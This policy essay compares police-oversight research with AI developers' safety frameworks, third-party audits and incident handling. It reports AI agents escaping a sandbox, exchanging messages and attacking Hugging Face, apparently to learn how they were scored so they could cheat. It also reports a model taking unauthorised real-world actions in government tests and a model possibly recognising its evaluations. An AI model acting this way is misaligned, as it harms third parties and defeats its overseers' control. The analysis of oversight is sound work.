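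Resistance in the police cases included footage that arrived after a deadline, hundreds of cases closed without review, and commanders who ordered a monitor out of the building. In New York, much changed under the same law when a more cooperative commissioner took over. A government designing a licensing system for AI should probably start with the example of aviation or nuclear power, but an auditor who can see only what a developer agrees to share will find more useful warnings in the police research.

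## What does the evidence suggest for AI developers' safety frameworks?

The police evidence suggests that AI developers should record their reasons before they release a model, give the final decision to people who do not profit from it, and decide in advance what happens if a model crosses a danger threshold. Only the first recommendation has fairly good support, and that support comes mainly from one police department. Company leaders usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the companies can rewrite the rules they apply.

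### From danger threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and speed up AI research. Each of these abilities could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

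Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The committee uses both the scores and its own judgement to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

If a model has reached OpenAI's High or Critical capability level, a second report describes the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and limiting who gets access. The committee can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development"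 until it has specified them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar sequence. The company sets alert thresholds below its danger thresholds, so that staff examine a model more closely before it becomes dangerous. For the most dangerous models, staff must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. But Google DeepMind identifies the people who judge that argument only as "the appropriate governance function". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

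Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regular reports. Anthropic publishes an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company.

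### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a different unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

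On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, although Astra may have recognised the tests.

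It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt. It continued smaller-scale training in August under stricter controls, which the rule allowed only if those controls counted as the safeguards specified for a Critical model. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, which mostly dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it declared Astra Critical without announcing a new version.

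OpenAI wrote the rule, assessed the model and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework may well have slowed Astra down, but the company might have paused anyway because the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed it. Researchers who study police departments after a scandal have the same difficulty separating the effect of oversight from the effect of the scandal.

### Who finds a breach, and what follows

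Employees are most likely to notice when a developer breaks its framework. Anthropic lets them report breaches anonymously, offers more than one person to report to, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Its board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review, which checks whether it followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern and investigates it internally. Google DeepMind assesses its own compliance at least once a year.

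Anthropic and OpenAI both promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for breaches, but don't say what that would be. If a proven breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board and "may" tell the public.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is a small example of the problem. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, and outsiders could hardly have discovered these lapses if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. But a deadline is a weak constraint if the company can extend it after missing it.

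Definitions can matter as much as deadlines. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second test requires the pace of progress to double, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the normal rate is a ninefold improvement a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, that would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

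Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the second test is not met if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is plausible: progress would then be less likely to accelerate out of control. However, the same threshold determines when Anthropic must seek outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and when some of its promises to delay apply. A technical definition can therefore decide whether a safeguard applies, as with the New York police department's 60-day cut-off.

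### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Keeping that promise could have meant pausing development. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

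Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

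Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

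Neither promise covers a close race against one careless competitor, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

The new policy also added requirements. Anthropic must publish safety goals and grade its progress toward them, although it describes them as goals rather than hard commitments. It must also state in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, which gives critics a definite admission to respond to.

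Critics mainly object that Anthropic changed the terms of its commitment. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. If Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have said so. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

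Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little. Police research cannot refute it because police departments do not compete. But the critics are right that the old promise was more useful to outsiders, who could learn from it what Anthropic would do when stopping was expensive. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to stop.

### When competitors are less careful

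Other developers also leave room to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to do so if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

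Google DeepMind considers competitors' safeguards in its ordinary risk assessment. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It recommends very strong security for models that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt this security.

This reasoning is sound when one company follows it but dangerous when they all do. Suppose five developers have models that could help criminals. Each can truthfully say that weakening its own safeguards adds little danger, because criminals can already use the other four models. If all five weaken their safeguards for this reason, criminals can choose among five poorly protected models.

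OpenAI's conditions are the clearest protection against a developer weakening its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. If OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response to a competitor, it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than that competitor's. At Anthropic, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Google DeepMind's framework would be stronger if it required the company to disclose when competitors' weaker safeguards had affected a release.

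Companies cannot solve this problem alone, and two of them say so. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to jointly slow the most advanced work, and for governments to change the incentives and help monitor compliance.

### Should safety teams be independent of the chief executive?

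Caputo argued in 2024 that internal safety teams need protection from the leaders whose plans they assess. At OpenAI, leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who rotated every year and had no protection against removal. The board relied on this group and the preparedness team, which assessed dangerous capabilities, for the information it needed to challenge the chief executive. If the preparedness team found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

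Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to both groups, that members be protected against removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into useful products. He also thought governments would still need to regulate developers.

His caution about boards comes from OpenAI's history. In November 2023 its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days he was back and new directors were replacing the board. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last.

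A dispute in 2026 shows how little outsiders know about a safety team's position. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. That could put expertise where it is needed, or leave nobody with a full view of the risks. Under Caputo's proposals, the board would at least have had a formal say in who did this work.

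The best reply to Caputo is that insiders know the systems. A safety researcher who works beside the engineers may hear about a strange result months before it appears in a report, and engineers may tell less to a team that behaves like an inspectorate. Northern Ireland's inspectors accepted a version of this argument when they said the police ombudsman needed staff with police experience.

But insiders can find problems without their boss deciding whether those problems matter. The rewritten reports in Northern Ireland show the danger of giving a boss that power. A developer could keep its safety researchers close to the engineers and send their unedited conclusions to the board. No police study has tested this arrangement, so the case for it rests on a few well-documented failures.

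Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed attempt at independence among the three companies. It can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The board must consult the trust on changes to the policy but does not need its consent. The trust also has indirect power because it elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's coverage of the company's share filing in October 2026.

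Its main weakness is probably that the trustees depend on briefings from Anthropic for information, much as New York's civilian board depends on the police for footage. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the published version were misleading. Until July 2026, it had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now gives those staff a version with minimal redactions, because some details are too sensitive to share so widely.

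### Which promises the law can enforce

Some laws now make published frameworks legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

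New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A single California penalty would be far smaller, although several violations or bad publicity could cost more.

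These laws may not cover a developer's strictest promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California law and as a public summary of the one it needs under the European code. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Readers deciding whether to rely on a promise to halt or delay can check whether it appears in the document that a regulator can enforce.

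A duty to follow a published framework can also encourage companies to write vague ones, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to stop training at a certain test score. Police consent decrees partly avoid this problem because the government negotiates the terms and a judge must approve them.

Enforcement is at an early stage. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The case is too recent to show whether the threat of legal action changes developers' behavior.

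### What developers should change

Developers should write down why they consider a model safe enough before they release it, and send the note to someone who can challenge it. New York's order on street stops supports this fairly well, although it is a single case and concerned police officers, not companies.

OpenAI already documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic doesn't explain some decisions to use new models internally until its next risk report, which could be months later. A dated note written at the time of the decision would make it harder to invent a better reason afterwards. The note should record the test results, any disagreement among staff and any evidence about competitors that affected the decision. Staff will treat it as a formality unless they expect the board or an outside reviewer to read it.

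The case for separating the person who decides from those who benefit is weaker and rests mainly on New York's experience with successive commissioners. Researchers have not shown that moving the final decision outside a police department improves officers' conduct, largely because so few civilian bodies have that power.

A modest version is still worth trying because it would require little. A board committee whose members hold no company shares could have a veto over the release of any model that crosses the highest danger threshold. OpenAI's leadership could then no longer overrule the Safety Advisory Group's objections on its own. The committee would need its own technical advisers, or it would end up relying on the people it was supposed to check.

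The evidence for setting consequences in advance is also weak, but somewhat more direct. The Chicago research on sustained complaints is about individual officers' careers, so it is a poor guide to how a company would respond. The Cincinnati case is closer, because the police there faced a known consequence for refusing to cooperate, and a judge imposed it.

Anthropic has good reason to object to rigid rules, because it found that tests chosen years ahead became outdated and that fixed lists of safeguards did not suit later models. A developer can still decide in advance what happens when a model fails a test, even if the tests themselves change. OpenAI's rule to halt development would be much clearer if it specified the kinds of training that must stop, the evidence needed to restart them and the person who can approve the restart.

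Developers should also stop weakening a rule while they are deciding whether a model complies with it. They could apply any weaker version only to models whose training begins after they publish it. Researchers have not tested this in policing either, but it would prevent the most obvious abuse and still let developers correct a bad rule.

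## What does the evidence suggest for third-party audits of AI developers?

The police evidence suggests that auditors of AI developers need direct access to internal records, and that developers should not be able to choose, dismiss or silence their auditors. At present, developers control most of these arrangements. Anthropic has let outside evaluators publish sharp criticism, but it has removed much of the evidence behind some of their conclusions. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to make auditors more independent, but under each proposal developers could still influence auditors in at least one of the ways that police have influenced their overseers.

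### What an auditor can check

An auditor can test a model, review the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, or check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, its model may be harmless even though staff skipped a test they had promised to run, or the developer may follow every step of a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

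Testing a model needs the least access. Anyone can question a public model, but its answers depend on its safeguards as well as its abilities. Evaluators therefore prefer versions with fewer safeguards, which they usually reach through an API, a connection that lets their software send the model tasks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before its release. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Solving a task shows that a model is at least that capable, but evaluators need tasks it fails to show that it isn't capable of something worse, and METR did not have enough of them.

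METR relied more on Anthropic when it assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could see the model's written reasoning. But its main evidence was its knowledge of earlier models and the information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

An auditor reviewing a risk argument needs the unredacted text and the data behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Its argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone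 unnoticed. An auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

This kind of review can find mistakes that no test of the model would reveal. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

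To check compliance, an auditor needs dated records, system logs and conversations with staff to establish when the tests ran, who approved the release and which warnings the approvers had seen. In its first year under its policy, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, which an auditor could not have discovered by examining the model alone.

METR now has enough access for all three kinds of work. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Chicago's civilian investigators have similarly direct access to body-camera footage.

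Deep access also creates a security risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An auditor that held the secrets of several developers would be an attractive target. Keeping the evidence on the developer's own machines reduces that danger, though it may let the developer see what the auditors examine.

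### METR's review of the August risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the claim was correct.

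They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If a risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it can rise sharply with the next model, and Anthropic released newer models within months. In an invented example, a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, is capable of causing one and gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or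 1 in 40.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did disclose some unflattering information, though, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

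METR reached a similar verdict in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), for which it had much better access, including the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In May, October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but criticised how the company had reached it or where Anthropic stood against its own threshold. We would expect this from an honest reviewer of a company whose models are not yet very dangerous. But a reviewer reluctant to say "no" might produce the same pattern, and three reviews are too few to tell the difference.

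### Who set the terms?

Anthropic set the most important terms of the October review, under which it could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR wrote the first draft and Anthropic could edit it, but METR approved the final text. METR did that work unpaid, so it had no fee to lose, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to see anything.

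A company's veto over publication can have an effect even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who want their work published may soften their wording in advance. If the company does block a review, the public might never hear of it. New York's police commissioner now follows most of the civilian board's recommendations, but the same law would let a successor stop.

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto when it took the six evaluators into its offices. It kept the right to redact confidential information, and soon used it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information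 "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a legitimate reason, since helping careless competitors move faster would not make anyone safer. But the redactions prevent readers from checking the conclusions. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it, so an outside scientist might have interpreted it differently.

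METR did have the right to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. This protects readers because they know roughly where the gaps are. Audits can also be done without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from those noted in the text, the companies made no redactions that were important to its conclusions.

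In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, thinks this would let outside scientists judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. It would also let developers learn from one another's safety methods.

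### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

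The strongest argument is the one about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. When Cincinnati's police commanders ordered a member of the monitoring team out of their headquarters, the monitor could go to a judge, whereas METR could only tell the public if Anthropic told it to leave.

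The police evidence on personal ties is more mixed. In Northern Ireland, inspectors worried less about investigators with a police background than about the few people who controlled the secret material and approved the final reports. Excluding everyone with friends in the industry might leave almost nobody qualified to audit AI developers, so an auditor could instead keep staff off cases involving friends or former employers and put senior staff without such ties in charge of the conclusions.

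Giving advice could compromise METR more gradually. Its May review made a useful recommendation for better surveys, but if METR later reviews those surveys, it will partly be judging its own advice. The Queensland commission risked doing the same when it helped police managers. One team could advise the company and another assess it, although that is difficult for a small non-profit.

### Licensed verifiers

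Several proposals would replace these private agreements with law. Hadfield and Freedman propose in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that governments license independent verification organisations. The government would decide which outcomes it wanted, for example on biological risk or child safety. Private verifiers would compete for licences by showing that their methods were sound, and those that won licences would design and run the tests. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or fell behind the technology.

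The best argument for this design is that it divides the work sensibly. AI companies have most of the technical knowledge, but the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept belongs to governments. Governments struggle to turn "make AI safe" into a test, and AI can change within weeks. A specialist verifier could update its methods without waiting for a new law.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. A bill in Ohio would give developers a legal reason to take part by having courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it proved otherwise.

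Connecticut has gone furthest toward third-party audits. It passed a law in spring 2026 creating a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The verifiers' certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, but it failed. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers.

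The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers that certify them. A verifier that refuses a certificate may lose the client, and other clients will notice. Competition among verifiers, which is meant to produce better tests, could also reward leniency.

The power to revoke a licence only partly answers this objection. The regulator would first have to notice that a verifier was too lenient, and the regulator's lack of technical knowledge is one of the main reasons for using verifiers. If a verifier approves every client, it could be lax, or its clients could all be safe. Officials would also have to be willing to revoke the licence, and Chicago's police oversight board apparently never used its power to fire officers.

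Police research offers little evidence on auditors' fees, but court-appointed monitors are a useful comparison. A judge appoints the monitor and the city pays, and police organisations complain that monitors have a financial reason to keep finding fault. An auditor that an AI developer can replace has a financial reason to overlook problems. The power to dismiss an auditor therefore probably matters more than who pays.

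Certificates also work poorly for misalignment risk. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. A verifier could reasonably certify that a company ran its tests on time, but a certificate would have reduced METR's October review of misalignment to "low risk" and left out the reason for that rating, which was the most useful part.

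### Insurance instead of certificates

LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would have their own money at stake. Suppose a verifier would lose a $5 million annual fee from a developer by refusing a certificate, while an insurer has promised to pay up to $1 billion. If careless safety work raises the chance of a full payout by one percentage point, the insurer's expected loss rises by $10 million, which gives it a good reason to look closely and charge more.

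The insurer's incentive weakens for the worst disasters, because its loss stops at the policy limit, however many people are hurt. Insurers also have few past claims to use in pricing rare events. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable for what. Insurance looks more promising for frequent, moderately expensive harms than for catastrophes.

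### An industry regulator like FINRA

Another proposal would give developers no choice of auditor. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join FINRA and pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

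*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the most detailed design. Any American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join a body modeled on FINRA. The body's full-time staff would examine how members chose their data, trained their models and monitored them afterwards. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the company meant to use them only internally. A member could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court.

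Thomas's best argument is that an industry body could pay what good AI engineers earn, which Congress does not normally let government agencies do. He puts that pay at about $1 million a year each, or $50 million for a team of 50. He would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, with a minimum and a maximum set by law, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. He also expects developers to favour strict checks on their rivals, although they might equally agree to go easy on one another.

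Industry capture is the obvious danger, so Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But under his plan, each new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independents. On a board with FINRA's numbers, five of the ten industry members could block any independent candidate by withholding their votes. New York's police commissioner picks a few of the civilian board's members but can't veto the others. Thomas wants members whom the industry respects, but consulting the industry would be a safer way to find them than giving it a veto.

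Thomas's plan handles secondments better than Queensland's system, in which seconded police officers carried out investigations. Companies would lend experts to the committees that draft rules, but permanent staff would conduct the examinations. The borrowed experts could still write rules that are too easy to follow, so Thomas would let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. That threat would work only if the agency had the expertise and the will to carry it out.

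Developers are already trying to influence the law, as police unions do. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

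### Testing by governments

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK's AISI tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off and the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own account in August 2026, although the incident embarrassed both it and Anthropic. It no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. Developers still give AISI access voluntarily, which is why Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1.

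In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That is longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, but still short if testers have to invent harder tasks. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

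The case for government testing is that a government can use classified knowledge about weapons and, unlike private evaluators, can stop a release. Thomas sees the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the natural core of a new supervisor because it already has much of the expertise.

But the June withdrawal shows how unpredictable that power can be without published rules. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether officials had been too strict in June or too lenient in July.

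Moving the work to another agency would not solve this, because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The Commerce Department also traditionally promotes American industry. Officials who both help a company sell its models abroad and decide whether those models are safe would have the same kind of conflict of interest as a police overseer that runs joint operations with the police.

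### Safeguards for any design

Access to evidence has the best support from police research, although that support comes from documented failures rather than controlled comparisons. New York's experience suggests that a legal duty to cooperate is not enough without a deadline. An AI auditor should be able to search records directly and speak to staff without a manager present. When the auditor must request something, the law or contract should set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

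A regulator, or another body that the developer does not control, should assign the auditor for a fixed term. It could choose by lottery among licensed auditors. A lottery would help a regulator see which auditors were lenient, much as chance assignment let Jordan and Kim compare investigators in Chicago. With only a few large developers to audit, that comparison could take years. Giving two auditors the same model and records, without letting them confer, would reveal disagreements sooner.

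The fees should come from a common fund with a legal minimum. This would stop a developer from punishing an unwelcome finding, and the minimum would make it harder for politicians to underfund the auditors. Northern Ireland's ombudsman had strong powers but too few staff to use them fully. Licensed verifiers could work this way too. They would compete for licences instead of clients, which would keep much of the expertise that Hadfield and Freedman want without letting developers choose their own verifier.

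Auditors should have the right to publish their conclusions, their reasons and any disagreement with the company. A developer should be able to ask for redactions, but someone else should decide on them. A government body with security clearance should receive the full text. Auditors should also explain in the published version what would make their conclusion out of date. For the conclusion of METR's October review, that would be a model with substantially greater capabilities.

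An audit alone does not oblige a developer to act on the auditor's findings. A regulator could require the company to fix a serious problem before release or explain publicly why it disagrees, and a court could settle the dispute. Without such a requirement, an audit could have as little force as the Justice Department's advice letters to police departments.

Developers can adopt most of these safeguards without legislation. Anthropic voluntarily gave up its veto over METR's publications, but could later demand it back as a condition of access. It could make this commitment more credible by signing a multi-year contract that it had no right to cancel, and by letting an outside body decide on redactions.

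## What does the evidence suggest for handling AI incidents?

Outsiders need to hear about an AI incident early and to examine the records without relying on the developer's goodwill. The handling of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met neither condition. A California official said the attack fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law, and the independent investigators worked largely on OpenAI's terms. Research on policing supports making small incidents easy to report and taking control of the evidence away from whoever is under investigation. It is less useful for answering the main objection, that developers may record and disclose less if any admission can end up in a lawsuit.

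### How the attack became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that would have hidden their full ability, and had confined the models to an environment that should have had no internet access. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. Some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test so that the agents could cheat.

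Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

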